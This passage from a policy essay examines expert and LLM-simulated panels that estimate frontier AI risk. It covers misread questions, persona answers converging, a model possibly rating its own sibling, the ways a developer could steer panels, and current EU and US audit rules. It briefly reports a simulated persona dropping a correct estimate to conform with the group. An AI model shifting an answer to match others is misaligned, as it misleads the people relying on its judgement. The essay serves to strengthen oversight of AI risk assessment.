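In the ransomware study, most of the personas made the same error. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. The question about the average ransom did not make clear whether to include victims who pay nothing. The human experts took it to mean the average among those who pay, which Lorenz and Fritz treat as the intended reading. With both language models, four of the five personas started instead from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

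Discussion then made the Opus panel's estimates worse. One persona had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After seeing the mediator's summary, it lowered its answer to $275,000, and its stated reason was that the first answer had been an outlier. The corresponding persona on GPT-5.1 kept its answer on the grounds that the others had probably confused two quantities. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first answer was within 6% of $550,000.

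Adding personas would do little to prevent this. Under the formula for shared errors given earlier, if five equally accurate personas have errors with a correlation of 0.9, the typical error of their average is 96% of one persona's. With 50 personas, it is 95%. The 0.9 correlation is an assumption, but Lorenz and Fritz found other signs that the personas matter little. Replacing the security specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the estimates in SaferAI's pilot by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

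Agreement among the personas is weak evidence that they are right. On the ransomware questions, answers from different personas on the same language model started 2.4 points apart, and the mediator's summary reduced the gap to 0.5. Answers from the same persona on different language models started 4.8 points apart and ended 4.4 apart. A report that gave only the final spread from one model would make the panel look almost unanimous. Organisers should publish the first-round answers and use language models from at least two companies.

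Because a simulated panel costs only $11 to rerun, someone who dislikes its answer can change a persona, run the panel again and publish only the second result. The organisers should fix the number of runs in advance and keep the results of all of them.

### A model judging its sibling

A developer would naturally use its own language model to simulate a panel, since this costs little and keeps confidential test results inside the company. But a new model and its predecessor usually share training data and methods. If the older model simulates the panel and has a blind spot about some kind of attack, it may underrate the new model's ability to carry out that attack. The developer may also have trained both models, intentionally or not, to describe its products in reassuring terms.

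SaferAI's study came close to having a model rate itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the simulated estimates, and its own score on Cybench helped define what current AI could do. The prompts described a hypothetical model, so Sonnet 4.5 was not knowingly rating itself. There is no evidence that it favoured Anthropic, but the study wasn't designed to detect such a bias.

Hiding the new model's name as a precaution could make the predictions much less accurate, because most of the accuracy in the hidden-score tests came from the names. Using another company's model would be better. Lorenz and Fritz found that GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, predicted hidden scores about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. The two downloadable models came out after the benchmarks, so their training data may have included some of the answers. An auditor could run either one on its own computers without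 sending the developer's results to a competitor.

A human expert can also check simulated estimates faster than a panel can produce its own. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and one set of figures, and they worry elsewhere that reviewers who see a finished estimate will stay too close to it.

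For now, simulated panels look most useful for testing draft questions. Before day 1 of the ten-day schedule, organisers could put the draft question to two or three language models and check whether their reasons show different interpretations. The human experts had no trouble with the ransom question, so organisers would sometimes fix wording that didn't need it. But two of the nine people in SaferAI's pilot misread their question, and if organisers find an ambiguity beforehand, they can correct it without losing anyone's answers.

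## Whether outsiders can check and rely on the record

A panel can follow every step of a protocol and still give the answer its organiser wanted, because the organiser, who may be the developer, decides whom to invite, what to ask and what the experts see. An outsider who receives only the finished record may find nothing wrong with it.

### How a developer could steer a panel

Suppose ten specialists are qualified to judge the chance that more than 20 of the 100 graduates succeed, and would honestly answer 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Their average is 24.5%. A developer that knows roughly what each specialist worries about can invite the five least worried and get an average of 9%. The five most worried would have averaged 40%.

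A developer can also make a reassuring result more likely by running several panels and reporting only the lowest estimate. If a fairly chosen panel has a 30% chance of coming out below the developer's limit, running three raises the chance that at least one does to 66%.

Selective follow-ups, like those in the Opus 4.6 survey, can shift a count even when nobody applies pressure. Suppose 20 employees split evenly on whether a model is dangerous, and two people on each side have misread the question. If the company contacts everyone, all four switch sides and the split stays ten to ten. If it contacts only the ten who see danger, two of them switch, leaving eight who see danger and twelve who don't.

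Wording can mislead readers as well as experts. The Opus 4.6 survey asked what the model could do with "modest" improvements to its tools and scaffolding. METR noticed that Anthropic's Risk Report left out "modest". This slightly overstated the result, because staff who doubt that modest improvements would be enough may still think that large ones would be. METR expected Anthropic to restore the word.

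A developer could also send the panel transcripts of the model's failures and hold back its successes. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, requires developers to give the regulator at least five randomly chosen samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An organiser could apply the same rule to the experts' evidence to make this kind of selection harder.

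Finally, an average can hide disagreement. The five security specialists averaged 21%, although one of them said 60%. Five experts who answered 19%, 20%, 21%, 22% and 23% would have the same average.

| What the developer does | Entry that would expose it | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Picks reassuring experts | A selection rule written before recruitment, and a list of everyone invited, including those who refused | Critics whom nobody considered eligible |
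| Words the question to suit itself | The exact question and its earlier drafts, printed beside the published claim | Wordings that it tried out informally on colleagues |
| Shows only some of the evidence | An index of every test result, marking what the experts received and when | Tests that it never ran, or ran carelessly |
| Contacts only those who gave unwelcome answers | Timestamped first answers and the full text of every later message | A conversation in a corridor |
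| Reruns the panel until the result suits | A serial number for each panel, issued by an outsider before it starts | An informal poll beforehand |
| Sets the limit after seeing the answers | A decision rule written before the answers arrive | A limit chosen because everyone expected the answers to fall below it |
| Publishes only the average | Each expert's first and final answers | Whether she believed them |

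An auditor could find some of what the entries miss by privately asking each expert whether anyone had talked to her about her answer. This relies on the experts being candid, but a developer who had discussed answers with them would at least have to worry that one of them would say so.

Most of these entries are reliable only if their dates are, and a developer can backdate its own files. The simplest remedy is for the developer to send each file to an outside body on the day it is created. If the contents are secret, the developer can instead send a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single digit in the file changes the hash, so anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the original. But a developer could send hashes of five different decision rules and later reveal only the one that suited it, so the outside body has to publish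 how many hashes it received for each panel.

### The Opus 4.6 question, rewritten

The crucial question in the Opus 4.6 survey included no test of "replacement" and did not let staff give their own probabilities. A version that somebody could score might read:

> An outside organiser will draw 20 assignments at random from those the company gave its entry-level researchers in the last quarter of 2025. Engineers may spend up to 200 hours improving the software around Opus 4.6. The model will then attempt every assignment without human help. Two senior researchers, who do not know which work is the model's, will compare each result with the employee's. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that by 30 April 2026 both will have rated at least 16 of the model's 20 results as good as the employee's or better?

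The question uses 200 hours in place of "modest" and 16 results in place of "drop-in replacement". Critics can see both numbers and argue for others. The question is narrower than Anthropic's threshold because it leaves out noticing problems that nobody assigned, which researchers also do. The senior researchers might also recognise the model's style.

The company needs the experts' answers because the trial would finish long after the release decision. The trial would also take a lot of senior researchers' time. To save money, the outside body could require it for, say, one release in three, chosen at random after the final answers arrive. The experts would not know beforehand which answers would be scored, so they would have reason to take every question seriously.

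Here is a record for three invented experts. A real panel should be larger and should also answer calibration questions.

| Date in 2026 | Entry |
|---|---|
| 12 January | The organiser lodges the question and the rules with an outside body. The company will treat the threshold as crossed if the mean of the final answers is 10% or more |
| 14 January | The organiser draws three people by lot from a list of 30. One declines for lack of time, and the organiser draws a replacement |
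| 16 January | All three receive the same 24 documents and an index of the 31 that the company holds, with its reason for withholding each of the other seven |
| 23 January | First answers arrive |
| 26 January | The organiser sends all three the same message, asking what help they assumed the model would get |
| 27 January | The experts discuss their reasons |
| 28 January | Final answers arrive |
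| 29 January | Two people separately calculate the mean, which is 12.7% |
| 30 January | The company's decision-makers treat the threshold as crossed and sign the record |

| | First answer | Final answer | Reason for final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1, employee | 3% | 5% | "It loses track of long projects, though expert 2 has seen it finish a nine-day one" |
| Expert 2, employee | 8% | 8% | "Good at coding, poor when the goal is vague, and about a third of our assignments are vague" |
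| Expert 3, outside researcher | 35% | 25% | "I had assumed engineers could step in when it got stuck" |

On the original form, all three would have ticked the lowest option. If they could answer freely and a rule were fixed beforehand, the same beliefs would lead to stronger safeguards. Anthropic took a similar precaution with the real Opus 4.6, but readers could not trace it to any estimate.

An outsider can check that the mean is (5 + 8 + 25)/3 = 12.7%. She can also see that the decision is fragile. Using the median, which is 8%, would have reversed the decision. Leaving out expert 3 would have reversed it too, since the other two average 6.5%. Expert 3's revision looks like the correction of a real mistake, because the question does rule out human help. The discussion didn't change the decision, since the first answers averaged 15.3%, which would have led to the same result.

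Suppose the trial then takes place and the researchers accept only 12 of the 20 results. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0025, 0.0064 and 0.0625, so expert 3 did worst. One result can't show that 25% was unreasonable, but the outside body can keep the scores and see whether expert 3's probabilities for later models tend to be too high.

### Naming experts without attributing answers

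Cooke and Goossens recommend publishing experts' names separately from their answers. This protects experts from angry readers and from their employers, unless an employer is running the study and can see who gave each answer.

An employee judging her own company's model is in a weaker position, because a release may raise the value of her shares and her manager may have promised customers a date. METR reports that Anthropic sent direct messages to the employees whose answers in the Opus 4.6 survey implied more risk, so Anthropic must have been able to match names to answers. People who expect such a message may choose the answer that avoids one.

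An outside organiser could hold the only list that links names to answers, and pass on the developer's queries without revealing who received them. This hides identities poorly when the panel is small. In the invented record, for example, any manager who knows which employee ran the nine-day project can identify expert 2. A larger panel would help. The organiser could also paraphrase reasons that might identify an expert before the developer sees them, and keep the originals for the auditor.

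If the organiser hid everything about the experts, readers couldn't tell whether the low estimates came from people who profit from the release. The organiser could publish separate averages for employees and outsiders, provided each group has at least about five members. If the employees averaged 6% and the outsiders 25%, readers would reasonably ask whether the outsiders had missed something or the employees' stake in the release had biased their estimates.

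Sackman complained that anonymous panellists are accountable to nobody. Permanent labels would partly address his complaint. If expert 2 keeps that label on every panel, outsiders can follow her record without learning her name, and if she habitually skews her estimates to please her employer, she will build up a poor score. This only works if the company runs the trials regularly. Even then, she could answer honestly on routine questions and skew her estimate only on the one that matters.

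I think keeping employees anonymous to their employer should take priority. A developer can punish a high estimate of risk far more easily than a low one, so naming employees to their managers would bias the panel's estimates downward.

### Confidential evidence and METR's terms

Outside reviewers need to see some material they can't publish. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 risk report under a mutual non-disclosure agreement and could tell readers about any redactions, though Anthropic made none. Anthropic also held a general veto over publication, which METR says was because the review process was still a pilot. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

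A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer might soften a sentence to keep the company from suppressing the whole document. Readers couldn't detect that change as they could a marked redaction. There is no sign that METR did this, and its review was critical enough to make it seem unlikely. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was conducting a review, so people would have asked why if none had appeared.

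METR handled its revisions well by describing in an appendix the two objections it had dropped. The organiser of an expert panel could do the same when a developer's reply leads the experts to drop a concern.

Outsiders may also have to take a lot on trust. In this review, METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave so much of its evidence out of the public report. Any outside endorsement should therefore list what the reviewer saw in full, what they saw only in summary, and what they requested but did not receive.

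The European Commission's code gives outside evaluators more freedom. When they test a model already on the market, the developer can delay or block publication for at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because the findings would materially increase the risk. These terms cover testing, not reviews like METR's, but they would suit an expert panel. The developer could redact a reason that explains how to carry out an attack, but it should have no right to redact a percentage, since that gives an attacker almost no help.

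### What current rules require

The European Commission's code never uses the term "expert elicitation". It uses "elicitation" for technical work that brings out a model's full abilities during testing. Expert interviews and panels appear once, in a list of optional ways to gather background information that isn't tied to a particular model.

Developers that sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. The estimate may be a probability distribution or just a single word such as "moderate". Before releasing a model, they must normally send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies their decision, explains how they made it, and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The Montserrat panel's rule that its estimates lapsed after a significant event would meet that last requirement.

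The report must include all relevant test results and explain how the developer scored them, but the code does not require the same for experts' answers. A developer could apparently comply by writing that it had consulted 16 employees, without giving their individual estimates. The developer must also keep track of its key decisions, but it can wait until the AI Office asks before compiling the information, so it does not have to file a decision rule in advance.

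The code gives developers a reason to go further and measure their accuracy by recording dated probabilities and later outcomes. It requires a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties in the assessment, and gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. A developer whose past judgements all took the form "does not seem close" cannot report how accurate they were.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits, starting in 2028, for developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, comply with that framework, and hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not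 have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

The Act's framework and audit provisions don't mention expert elicitation either. Auditors check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so their demands depend on what the developer wrote. If the developer wrote that senior staff will consider the evidence, the auditor can confirm little more than that they did, whereas if it committed to a panel, a selection rule and a limit of 10%, the auditor can check all three. A developer that later made a material change to that commitment would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

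Auditors must receive all the materials they reasonably need, without redactions, but the developer may make them work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor could still recalculate a panel's average there, but might be unable to take the answers away to compare them with next year's. An annual audit would also come after several releases, if Anthropic's recent pace is typical.

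The public receives only a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and the developer generally has to describe and justify its redactions. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The EU's arrangement is stronger in this respect because the AI Office receives the developer's own report without redactions, except those that national security law requires.

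California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require an audit. According to DLA Piper, the Illinois Act was the only AI law in the United States to require one as of July 2026. The firm's comparison of the Illinois, California and New York laws mentions no duty to record individual experts' judgements.

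Employees who give unwelcome estimates also have little explicit protection. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the Illinois Act as prohibiting retaliation against people who disclose violations of it in good faith, but an expert who gives an estimate of 60% has not disclosed a violation. The EU code comes closer to protecting such experts, since it describes a healthy company as one that gives its risk assessors enough independence to be unbiased. Developers could extend their own anti-retaliation policies to cover panel answers without waiting for a new law.

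These rules lack detail, perhaps partly because specialists have given little attention to records. Ziosi and colleagues list recording and reporting among the activities that most risk management standards include, but leave them out of their survey of open problems to keep its scope manageable.

### False precision and cover

A figure of 12.7% looks more precise than three people's guesses can justify. Narayanan and Kapoor made this complaint about estimates of the probability of human extinction, and it applies to some extent here. Readers may remember the number but forget that it came from a panel's guesses. A company that treats 10% as its limit will also act differently at 9.9% and 10.1%, although no panel can tell the two apart.

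Murray and colleagues reply that words are worse than numbers. A prediction that AI will "significantly" raise the damage from cyberattacks is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction that damage will rise tenfold, so people learn less from it. Numbers also make it easier to locate a disagreement and to enforce a limit. They cite American aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The comparison makes AI risk estimates look more reliable than they are, because aircraft engineers have far more operating data behind theirs.

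Rounding the invented result to 13% would help a little to keep readers from mistaking the estimate for a measurement. Publishing the range of results with each expert left out in turn, which runs from 6.5% to 16.5%, would help more. The 10% limit falls inside that range, which is a good reason to set the limit lower than the risk the company would accept.

The worry that companies could use expert elicitation as cover is harder to dismiss. A company that wants to release a model could convene a respectable-looking panel, publish a long record, and answer every critic by pointing to the procedure. Illinois law may even encourage this. The Illinois General Assembly barred developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer accused of understating a risk could offer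 its panel's record as evidence that its statement was both reasonable and made in good faith.

However, the same file could damage the developer if it showed that the company went ahead with a release despite a mean estimate above the limit, or that it ran five panels and reported only one. A vague statement that staff had considered the matter would not carry this risk. A detailed record therefore gives little protection to a company that ignores its own panel, though it could still protect one that chose agreeable experts from the start.

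Lawyers may advise a company not to ask for probabilities, because an employee's written estimate of 25% would look terrible in court after a disaster. A developer that runs panels voluntarily can respond by abandoning them or asking softer questions. Doing either would be harder if regulators required the individual estimates, or if the developer's published framework had already promised them.
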